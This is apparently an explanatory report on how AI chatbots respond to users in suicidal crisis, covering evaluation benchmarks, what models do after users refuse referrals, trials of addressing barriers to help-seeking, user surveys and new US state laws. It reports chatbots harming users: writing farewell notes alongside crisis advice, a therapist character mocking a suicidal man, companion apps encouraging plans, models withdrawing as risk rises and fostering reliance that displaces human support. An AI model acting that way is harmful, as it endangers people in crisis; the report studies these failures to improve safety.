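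Chatbots showed the same weakness on both benchmarks. Rein and colleagues report that ten general-purpose models tested on VERA-MH did best at detecting risk, and that none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. The median for resources in DistressBench is much higher, at 70.3%, but a model can earn that score by meeting only some of the criteria. The top VERA-MH rating for guiding users to human care requires a chatbot to give suitable crisis resources, encourage professional care and contact with other people, offer ways of coping, and address whatever is stopping the person from seeking help.

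Like VERA-MH, DistressBench scores only the chatbot's words, not crisis banners or anything that happens outside the conversation, such as an alert to a trusted contact. The scores may therefore understate the safety of products with a good banner.

### Help and harm in the same reply

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the versions that outside researchers usually test.

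Newer models did much better than older ones when the user was obviously in crisis. They were less reliable when the user asked them to do a task, such as writing a story or role-playing about suicide. According to Axios' *Study*, most models were too willing to help with such tasks, including writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been clear.

Models increasingly offered help and harmful material in the same reply. A model might urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they had asked for. This is still an improvement, because older models were more likely to provide the harmful material without expressing any concern. But an audit that only checks for a crisis line would count such a mixed reply as a success. Tests of handoffs should also check what else the reply contains, as DistressBench and VERA-MH both do.

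A chatbot can also judge the risk correctly and still reply badly. In one of Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations, Character.AI's therapist character recognised a man's suicidal thoughts and then mocked him.

### Whether the chatbot keeps talking

A chatbot can also recognise a crisis and withdraw from the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), the Sentio study of an open-source model discussed earlier, found some evidence of this. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client revealed one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, in each of seven messages. The therapists then marked what the model, OLMo-2-32b, had done in each of its 829 replies.

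The model invited the person to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of replies. As the person revealed more risk factors, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite them to keep talking. If the seventh message was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance in a first message. Judd and colleagues warn that people may experience this shift as stigma or abandonment and stop seeking help.

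The study covered one model, released in April 2025, and only five orderings of the seven risk factors. Withdrawal is still worth testing for, but it does not appear to be common among current commercial chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in September 2026, and 14 offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after the user had turned down a referral.

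### Where the tests agree

DistressBench, VERA-MH and Transluce's evaluation used different simulated users and standards, but their results were broadly similar. Recent models usually notice a clearly stated crisis and avoid openly encouraging suicide. They are less good at the next steps, such as calming the person and finding help that suits them.

Chatbots still have more trouble with indirect signs and long conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models with clinicians in 2026 and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually. Scale AI had testers try to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. In 18 of them, the testers recorded at least one serious failure by the model,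 most often agreeing with the user instead of responding to the crisis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them.

The agreement between the tests is reassuring, but they share weaknesses. All of them use simulated users, and DistressBench and VERA-MH also use AI judges. If real people hint at suicide in ways that simulations by clinicians and language models don't capture, all the tests could miss the same failures. The audit of Ash avoided this problem by using real conversations, but it covered only one app and needed access that outsiders rarely get. Companies could combine the two methods by running a public benchmark on each new model before release and auditing a random sample of real conversations afterwards.

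### When the person says no

Many people turn down the first referral. Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do next, using a script instead of a simulated user. In each of 2,550 conversations, the scripted messages disclosed suicidal thoughts and refused every referral, for example by saying the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot. After up to ten refusals, the script changed the subject to medieval history.

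Every conversation contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply and nearly always to a named service. This fits the finding that few DistressBench conversations lacked any route to help. After the first refusal, however, the chatbots differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept doing so through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. These are the shares of replies after a refusal that did each of four things:

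| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini's approach risks sounding like a recorded message. Claude's keeps the person talking, but it may let them rely on the chatbot as their only support. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending human help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. GPT-6 Sol's approach looks the most sensible because it kept recommending help while checking on the person's safety and continuing the conversation.

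In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped repeating the helpline number sooner. The changes were small for Claude, whose persistence was already close to zero, but OpenAI's newer models persisted only about half as long as their predecessors. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why. Developers may have been trying to make their models less repetitive, which would be reasonable if the models did something more helpful instead of repeating the number, but they did not.

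The severity of the risk made less difference than the choice of chatbot. When the user said they intended to act, chatbots kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals on average than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68.4% of conversations where the user intended to act, compared with 40.0% where the wish was passive.

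The scripted refusals were the same and came in the same order, whereas a real person might explain themselves or change their mind. The researchers also tested the models outside the companies' own apps. Someone using Claude's app would probably have seen a crisis banner even after Claude stopped mentioning outside help.

The most useful result is probably that only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the person to get help also asked what was stopping them. A chatbot can't address someone's fear of being overheard, or of the police, until it knows about it. Only a study of real users can show whether asking would lead more people to contact someone.

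## What people do after a referral: the Koko trial and two user studies

Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots hardly ever ask what is stopping someone from getting help. Years earlier, researchers had tested that question on real people in crisis using Koko, which later built the safety plan tool that Claude's banner links to. In 2017 Koko was a for-profit peer support network where members posted anonymously about stressful situations and other members helped them see things differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports what happened when Koko asked people why they would not use a crisis service and tried to address their reasons.

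### Who took part in the Koko trial

Between 10 August and 20 September 2017, 39,450 people signed up to Koko, and its server randomly assigned each to the intervention or to the usual version of the app. Classifiers scored every post for signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or an abuser. If a classifier was more than 95% confident, the system classified the post automatically. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post, which took 77 seconds on average. This process flagged 1,580 users, or 5.4% of those who posted.

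When Koko asked these users, 65.5% agreed that they were in crisis. The others said the software was wrong or that they had been writing about someone else. The researchers had expected only about 10% of flags to be false, because 90% of the posts the classifiers flagged in earlier tests were real crisis posts. But crisis posts seem to have been much more common in the test sample than on Koko. With the reported sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 98%, a system that flags 5.4% of posts would be right about roughly 65% of its flags, close to the share of users who agreed.

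Jaroszewski and colleagues kept all 1,580 in the trial, partly because someone who fears the police has a reason to deny being in crisis.

### How Koko answered people's reasons

Everyone whom the system flagged saw a list of crisis services for their country and type of problem. The control group then carried on using Koko as usual. The intervention group first had to say how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% of those who later completed the follow-up had answered "very likely", and Koko did nothing more to delay them. The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not using a crisis service:

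| Reason | Share of reluctant users who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Just wanted to chat | 53.1% |
| Did not want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts were too intense | 30.7% |
| Did not trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

Each choice opened a message of a few sentences. For example, people worried about the police read that active rescue happens in less than 1% of cases, close to Crisis Text Line's own figure. Where possible, the messages also acknowledged that the concern had merit and that other users shared it.

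The menu left out one common reason, that the person did not feel in danger and could handle things alone. Koko had no way to check whether this was true, and the researchers worried that contradicting people would put them off.

### What the trial found

About five hours later, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the intervention group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one extra person for every 11 who replied in the intervention group.

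However, only 652 of the 1,580 users (41.3%) replied. If none of the others used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23 users. People at high risk were somewhat less likely to reply, though this difference could be due to chance.

The effect on reluctant people may have been larger than these averages, because those who answered "very likely" never saw the messages. Of that willing group, 69.0% later reported using a service. If the control group contained the same share of willing people and they behaved the same way, about 32% of its reluctant members used a service, compared with 43.3% of those in the intervention group.

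The trial does not show whether the messages caused this difference. Koko never asked the control group how likely they were to use the services, and answering that question may itself have prompted some people to act. The type and number of messages that people read made no detectable difference to whether they used a service.

The biggest weakness is that the results depend on what people said they did. Of those who had told Koko they were not in crisis, 40.7% later said they had tried a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been hiding a crisis. Or people may have answered yes after only opening a link. This would affect both groups, but people who had just discussed their reluctance may have felt more pressure to say yes. Robert Morris, one of the three authors, also co-founded Koko.

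Crisis Text Line was by far the most popular service people named. In the intervention group, 18.5% said they had used it, compared with 5.2% who said they had used a suicide hotline. This is a reason for crisis banners to list a text line first when its wait is reasonable.

### A Dutch trial with a different result

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach in the Netherlands and found no increase in immediate contact. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national helpline. Around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

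The researchers randomly divided 1,222 people into two groups. All of them had severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The intervention group then read a message about that reason, with quotes from someone who had sought help and from two counsellors, while the control group read general advice. At the end, people could press a button to contact the helpline or leave.

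Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group pressed the helpline button, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the intervention group rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 versus 2.55 on a five-point scale).

A recorded click is a more objective measure than Koko's follow-up question. But it covers only the first few minutes, and someone can click without talking to a counsellor. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out who contacted it later.

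The two trials may be more consistent than they look. Koko asked only the intervention group about their reasons, while the Dutch researchers asked both groups. If the question itself helps, comparing the two Dutch groups would have hidden the benefit. About a third of each group pressed the button, far more than the usual share who visit the contact page. This fits the explanation, but study volunteers may be more open to help, and the trial showed them an obvious button.

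The most common reason in the Dutch trial, chosen by 27% of respondents, was that their problems were not serious enough. This is close to the reason Koko left out. A chatbot could respond by explaining that people can contact a crisis line before things become an emergency, and it could do this without judging how much danger the person is in.

Asking about obstacles takes a chatbot's maker little effort and seems unlikely to do harm. Koko's result makes it promising, but neither trial confirmed that anyone had spoken to a counsellor.

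### Helpline notices in search results

Search engines have displayed helpline notices since 2010 without asking people anything. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied searches about suicide in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing did not show them in Hong Kong or Taiwan. To test whether notices changed what people searched for next, the study compared Google and Bing users in those two places and found no significant difference.

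People who clicked on a notice were also about as likely to search for suicide again as people who did not (38.6% versus 40.1%). Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that notices do no harm and that any improvement in later searches is small. But they could not observe phone calls, so their data would not show when a notice worked by leading someone to call the number.

The wording of a notice may affect who responds. In *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) ran search advertisements for a support website in Australia, first without the word "suicide" or "suicidal" and five months later with it. People who had searched for things like loneliness or debt, without mentioning suicide, clicked on 5.11% of the advertisements with the gentler wording and 2.77% of those with the explicit wording.

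The researchers did not assign the wording at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Still, a banner headed "Suicide hotline" could put off people who show only indirect signs of risk. "Help is available", which both ChatGPT and Gemini use, seems a better heading for these people. This is not a reason for the chatbot to avoid the word "suicide" in conversation.

In *Connect with people you trust*, a presentation by a Google employee and a suicide researcher, Schneider and O'Connor (2023) recognised that users might not feel ready to call a hotline when they see the notice. Google then announced pre-written text messages that people could use to ask for help, according to FOX 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*. People still decide whether to ask for help, but they don't have to find the words themselves.

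### Warm handoffs and practice calls

Clinics can transfer people directly to a crisis line instead of only displaying its number. In a US study, staff phoned adolescents after emergency department visits and transferred 234 who were at risk to a crisis line during the call. The transfer succeeded in 94% of cases, and 84% of the adolescents told the counsellor about at least one way they coped. The adolescents were already on the phone with a person, so the result is better evidence of how reliable a transfer can be than of how many chatbot users would accept one.

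Clinicians can also prepare people before a crisis. Crisis Line Facilitation, first used in the US health system for veterans, is a single session of about an hour. The clinician and patient discuss a past suicidal crisis, what 988 does, and what might stop the patient from using it. The patient then makes a practice call, and they talk about how it went.

Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement*, report that participants in earlier studies felt more confident about calling and reported fewer suicide attempts afterwards. The researchers also interviewed ten patients and staff at a community mental health service about adapting the session for people with schizophrenia and related disorders. Interviewees thought a practice call could reduce the fear of not knowing what happens when someone answers. They also described fears of the police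 and hospital, which for some patients came from having been restrained before.

A chatbot could offer a simpler version by describing how a call usually begins and helping the person practise a first sentence. This might help someone who has seen the number but can't bring themselves to call, though nobody should have to rehearse before seeing the number.

More contact with services does not necessarily mean fewer suicide attempts. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports a trial of 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. Supportive letters were associated with more use of mental health care but not with fewer suicide attempts.

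A referral may also help people who never call. In *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, patients with borderline personality disorder had access to a hotline for a year. Only 34% used it, but 75% said that having it available had helped them avoid a suicide attempt or self-injury. Some may have felt calmer after thinking through what they would say. These are patients' own opinions, but they suggest that counting calls could understate how much a referral helps.

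### A survey of 202 people who confide in chatbots

The Koko and Dutch trials took place before chatbots like ChatGPT came into wide use. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Most (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%). Fewer said professional help was too expensive (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%).

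Another 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. A chatbot that asked about this problem could help the person think of someone who might step in, but reassurance that the police rarely come would not solve it.

Most respondents (89.1%) had received a suggestion from AI to seek professional or crisis support, and they approved of this more than of any other behaviour in the survey. The researchers then looked at whether people who received certain suggestions were more likely to contact someone:

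| Chatbot's suggestion | Person contacted | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional or crisis support | A professional | 1.09 | 0.66 to 1.86 |
| Professional or crisis support | A trusted person | 0.91 | 0.59 to 1.39 |
| A friend, relative or peer | A trusted person | 2.00 | 1.34 to 3.49 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 20% of one group contacted a professional, an odds ratio of 1.09 would mean that about 21% of the other group did, with a confidence interval from 14% to 32%. The survey is therefore compatible with referrals being fairly useful, having no effect or even discouraging people from contacting a professional.

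The result for friends and relatives is clearer, with an odds ratio of 2.00. At that ratio, a rate of 20% in one group would correspond to 33% in the other. Contacting a professional was also more strongly associated with the suggestion of a friend or relative than with the suggestion of professional help.

### Why the survey cannot show cause

The survey was cross-sectional. It asked people once about the past year, so a person might have called a friend before the chatbot suggested it.

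The people who received a suggestion may also have differed from those who did not. Someone with a close sister is likely to mention her to a chatbot, which may then suggest calling her, but that person might have called her even without the suggestion.

The same problem could hide a real benefit of crisis referrals. Chatbots probably suggest crisis support most often to people in the greatest danger, who may be the most reluctant to accept it. Even if referrals persuaded some of them, the group as a whole might contact professionals no more often than people at lower risk. The comparison is also harder because only about 22 of the 202 respondents had never received such a suggestion.

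A company could test whether these suggestions affect outcomes by randomly varying whether its chatbot suggests a friend, a professional or both, while showing everyone the same crisis banner. Without such a test, there is still a good practical case for suggesting both. Among American adults who sought help in a mental health crisis, 39.8% relied on family or friends and 17.5% contacted 988, according to *Mental Health Crises and Help Seeking Among US Adults in 2024*. A chatbot should first ask whom the person feels safe with, because a relative may be part of the problem.

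### Who wants a handoff

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked respondents to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide and partly want to act on it. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Respondents were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

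Three of the replies kept the chatbot engaged, and the other three offered resources or a human. For each person, the researchers took the average rank of the replies that kept the chatbot engaged and subtracted the average rank of the other three. The result could range from −3 to +3, and a positive number meant the person preferred the replies offering resources or a human.

The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. People at higher risk were less keen on a handoff, though the highest-risk group was almost evenly balanced between the two kinds of reply rather than opposed to human help. The question was hypothetical, and people may want something different during a crisis.

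### Fifty-three accounts of a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* collected written accounts in May and June 2025 from 53 American adults, who described a specific crisis in which they had turned to AI. The study also included interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently referred them to one. One person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

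The lack of calls among the 53 participants doesn't show that chatbot referrals never work. Only four described turning to AI with active suicidal thoughts, so many may not have received a referral. Even if all 53 had, zero calls would be compatible with a true call rate of up to about 6%. The study also recruited people who had used AI in a crisis, and someone who quickly moved on to a helpline may be less likely to remember the chatbot as the source of help.

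Many took other useful steps. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that helped them get through the night until they could call their therapist. A company that counted only calls to a crisis line would record this as a failure.

The experts thought that human connection was essential, but that some people need to work up to it. They suggested small steps, such as naming people who might be supportive or asking whether the person could go somewhere the next day. Several were wary of chatbots giving therapeutic advice. One pointed out that constant reassurance can make obsessive-compulsive disorder worse, so a reply that feels helpful may still do harm.

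### Trust and return after a referral

There is little evidence on how a referral affects someone's trust in the chatbot. The frustrated user in the study of 53 shows that repeated referrals can damage it. In the Koko trial, however, nearly three-quarters of those who replied said the bot had done a good job of helping them, and the groups did not differ significantly. Asking about obstacles therefore did not seem to annoy people, at least those who stayed long enough to answer.

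None of these studies measured whether people came back and confided again. After an unwelcome referral, someone might stop mentioning suicide, switch to a less careful chatbot or tell nobody. A company would then see fewer crises in its data and could mistake the drop for success.

Researchers also have poor data on whether people contact the services they are referred to. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them. Little research has examined this for chatbots either. The studies above recorded clicks, intentions and people's own reports, and none confirmed that a chatbot user had reached a counsellor after a referral.

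A company could get a better answer by using a separate web link for each version of its banner. The crisis line would report how many people arrived through each link and how many of them reached a counsellor, without identifying anyone. The counts would miss people who dialled the number themselves, but they would allow a fair comparison if the company assigned the banner versions to users at random.

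Such experiments need care because the participants are in crisis. downes.ca describes criticism of a Koko experiment, probably a later one than the trial above, run as "nonhuman subjects research" without some of the usual protections for participants. Experts told Motherboard it was anything from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Morris replied that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. Companies could ask users for permission in advance, as OpenAI does for Trusted Contact, and have an independent ethics board review their experiments.

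### Refer and stop, or stay as a bridge

This evidence bears on whether a chatbot should refer someone and end the conversation, as Google's policy required in early 2026, or keep talking until the person reaches human help. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that it should keep talking. They think companies refuse to engage mainly to avoid legal liability, and that a crisis is the wrong time to withhold support.

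The proposal models the chatbot on a gatekeeper, or community helper, as in QPR. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, stay supportive while making a referral, and work out with the person what they could realistically do next. It would also tell them that trained humans are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if they objected. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, with stricter limits for younger children.

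The best argument for keeping the chatbot in the conversation is that people often don't act on a cold referral. A teenager who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a standard message as a rejection and not try again. Most of the people who ignored Koko's list had reasons a conversation might address, but the chatbot can't address them once it stops replying. Judd and colleagues found that a model withdrew as risk increased, which is worrying for the same reason.

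The case for stopping is that a chatbot, unlike a crisis line number, can make a crisis worse and may replace the people it is supposed to refer users to. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54.0% of respondents said AI had done at least one of three harmful things: encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, the figure was 66.7%.

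Varadarajan and colleagues hypothesize that people could come to rely on a chatbot even if every reply were kind. Someone who fears being a burden may feel better after talking to the chatbot and decide not to tell a friend. They then never find out that the friend would have been glad to help, so they turn to the chatbot again in the next crisis. The paper cites experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them.

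Some of their results are consistent with it. Respondents with suicidal thoughts reported relying more on AI than the others did. Those whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking were also more likely to rely on AI and to use it in place of human support. AI was the only support that 16.3% of respondents used, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. But people with nobody else to talk to would probably rely more on a chatbot whatever it did, and cutting them off from it would not give them human support.

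Kaveladze and colleagues accept that reliance is a risk. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot. They suggest protecting developers who follow agreed guidelines from liability. This would benefit Microsoft, but it would also remove a reason for companies to stop replying to people in danger.

The main open question is whether further conversation after a referral makes someone more or less likely to reach a person. No study has compared continuing the conversation with ending it. The Koko trial comes closest, and it supports a short exchange about what is keeping the person from getting help, rather than hours of comfort. GPT-6 Sol could include such an exchange, since it continues the conversation while still recommending human help. If the person refuses to call, the chatbot could also help them write to a friend.

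The right choice also depends on how safely the chatbot responds. This approach would suit the general-purpose chatbots that did best in Liao and colleagues' test. It would be dangerous in the companion apps they tested, which often encouraged a user's plan. Until those apps can respond safely, they should connect the person directly to a crisis line as soon as they detect a crisis.

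## California's SB 243 and the state laws that followed

Until late 2025, chatbot makers in the United States mostly decided for themselves whether to refer someone in crisis to human help. New York began requiring some chatbots to make a referral in November 2025, California followed in January 2026, and several more states' laws take effect in January 2027. Most of these laws require only a cold referral, and none specifies whether the chatbot should keep talking afterwards.

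The industry group TechNet opposed California's SB 243, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

### Who has to comply

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over many interactions.

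This definition depends on what a system can do, not on how its maker markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT probably qualifies because it can draw on earlier conversations and many people confide in it.

The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, and voice assistants on stand-alone speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user. Because the first exemption is limited to bots used "only" for the listed purposes, a chatbot that most people use for work could still be covered by the law if others use it as a companion.

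When one company builds an app on another's model, the operator is presumably the company that offers the app. A developer who builds a companion app on Claude would then have to arrange their own crisis referrals, since Anthropic's crisis banner appears only in its own consumer app.

### One disclosure under SB 243

Suppose that at 1 a.m. one night in March 2027, a 30-year-old man in Fresno tells a companion app that he keeps wishing he were dead.

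An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish the details of the protocol on its website.

The man has expressed passive suicidal ideation, so the app must show him a notification that refers him to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. SB 243 does not set a deadline or wording for the notification. It also does not require the operator to check that the service is open and reachable from where he is, assess how serious the risk is, involve staff, or find out whether he called.

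The operator then adds one to its count of referrals. From 1 July 2027, it must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. The first report will cover 2026, and the 2028 report will include this man's referral. The operator must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and the office must post data from the reports online.

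The office itself could close. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Health's analysis of a later bill, notes that the law allows the state health department to have such an office but does not require it.

If the notification never appears and the man suffers an injury as a result, he can sue. He can ask for a court order, his legal costs, and the greater of his actual damages and $1,000 per violation. Proving that the missing notification led to the injury would be difficult. The company could argue that he would have ignored the notification, and the weak evidence on what people do after a referral would help its case.

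It is less clear whether SB 243 applies if he writes instead that his family would be better off without him. A crisis counsellor would ask whether he was thinking about suicide, but the law applies when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation, and it does not define "expresses". An operator would do best to show the notification anyway, since an unneeded one does little harm.

### How the other states differ

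New York's law is shorter and older. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, followed by a referral. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

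Washington's governor signed the next of these laws on 24 March 2026 (Fisher Phillips, *Controlling Companion Chatbots*). Oregon's became law a week later (FastDemocracy, *Relating to artificial intelligence companions*, 2026), and Connecticut's governor signed a broader online safety law on 27 May (BillTrack50, 2026). All three states' rules for companion chatbots take effect on 1 January 2027.

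| State | Trigger | Required action | Reporting | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, which operators must make reasonable efforts to detect | Refer the user to a crisis service | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Protocol on website, and yearly count of referrals to the state from July 2027 | Lawsuits by people harmed, at least $1,000 per violation |
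| Washington | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders, identified by reasonable methods | Refer the user to a crisis service | Protocol and yearly count on website and in the app | Attorney general and lawsuits by people harmed |
| Oregon | Ideation or intent concerning suicide or self-harm, detected by evidence-based methods | Give a link to 988, then do more if the user continues | Protocol and yearly count on a public website | Lawsuits by people harmed, at least $1,000 per violation |
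| Connecticut | Expressions of suicide or self-harm, detected by evidence-based methods | Respond according to clinical best practices | Protocol posted publicly | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

Of the four official texts above, only the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) names eating disorders. Like New York's law, it defines self-harm as intentional self-injury with or without the intent to die, so both clearly cover non-suicidal self-injury. SB 243 does not define "self-harm," but operators should still include non-suicidal self-injury, especially since all three missed cases in the audit of Ash involved it.

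Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a chatbot to provide "additional intervention" if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts or intent after receiving the referral link. The operator must use clinical expertise to design this intervention. For users it identifies as under 25, the operator can offer a youth peer support line instead of 988. Suicide prevention and mental health advocates promoted the bill, according to Miller Nash.

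Oregon's second step is probably the most useful requirement in the table, because many people turn down the first suggestion of help. Repeating the same number would hardly count as an additional intervention. It seems better to ask, as Koko did, what is keeping the person from calling.

Oregon's law may cover fewer chatbots than California's, though. Like New York, Oregon defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To qualify, the system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A general-purpose chatbot that seldom asks such questions might fall outside this definition. New York also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

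The broader definition suits crisis referrals better. People confide in whichever chatbot they already use, as Sophie Rottenberg did with ChatGPT, and adding a banner to a general-purpose product costs little. Narrower definitions make more sense for duties that are expensive or interrupt the conversation. CalBroadband, an industry group, recommended New York's definition when California was considering requiring such an interruption.

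### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

California, Oregon and Connecticut all require "evidence-based methods", but for different tasks. Oregon's operators must use them to detect what users express. California's must use them for "measuring" suicidal ideation, but this requirement appears in the part of SB 243 about annual reports, so it's unclear whether it also applies to the banner.

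*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (2026), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, questions whether anyone can comply with such a mandate. Wrigley and Hanson, who wrote it, know of no highly accurate or universally validated way to predict intent to self-harm at scale outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them brief surveys during the day, but both methods depend on what people disclose. Experts also disagree about which signals best predict risk.

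The argument is right about prediction, but these laws mostly concern what people express. The man in Fresno has said he wishes he were dead, and software usually recognises a statement that clear.

Indirect statements are a bigger problem. Wrigley and Hanson describe a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately but didn't say how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. No method catches every message like this without also flagging many harmless ones, and the laws do not specify how many missed messages or false alarms they allow.

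Wrigley and Hanson also point out that none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. This leaves operators uncertain, but a threshold could do more harm than good, because some people would lose the chatbot before reaching anyone else. The more important gap is that operators don't know how sensitive their detection has to be.

Supporters of these laws reply that waiting for a perfect method would leave people with no protection. Rutigliano, a Connecticut legislator, said that state's law was "certainly not perfect, but it is a start", according to a report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). In The Star's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025), Jai Jaisimha of the nonprofit Transparency Coalition similarly called SB 243 an important first step. The California Academy of Family Physicians supported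 the later bill, arguing that the technology already exists, is widely used and would not unduly burden developers.

The supporters are right about banners, which companies such as Anthropic and Google already show. Their argument is weaker for actions, such as suspending an account, that could hurt someone if the software is wrong.

Washington and New York avoid the problem by requiring "reasonable" methods or efforts. The standard can then rise as detection improves, and a court can compare an operator with its competitors. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects that vague requirements make it hard to know who has complied, and calls for clearly defined, testable ones.

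A state could answer part of this objection without choosing a method, by requiring each operator to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations every year and to publish how many people at risk received no referral. The sample would have to be large enough to include many people at risk, unlike the one in the Ash audit.

### When detection creates health data

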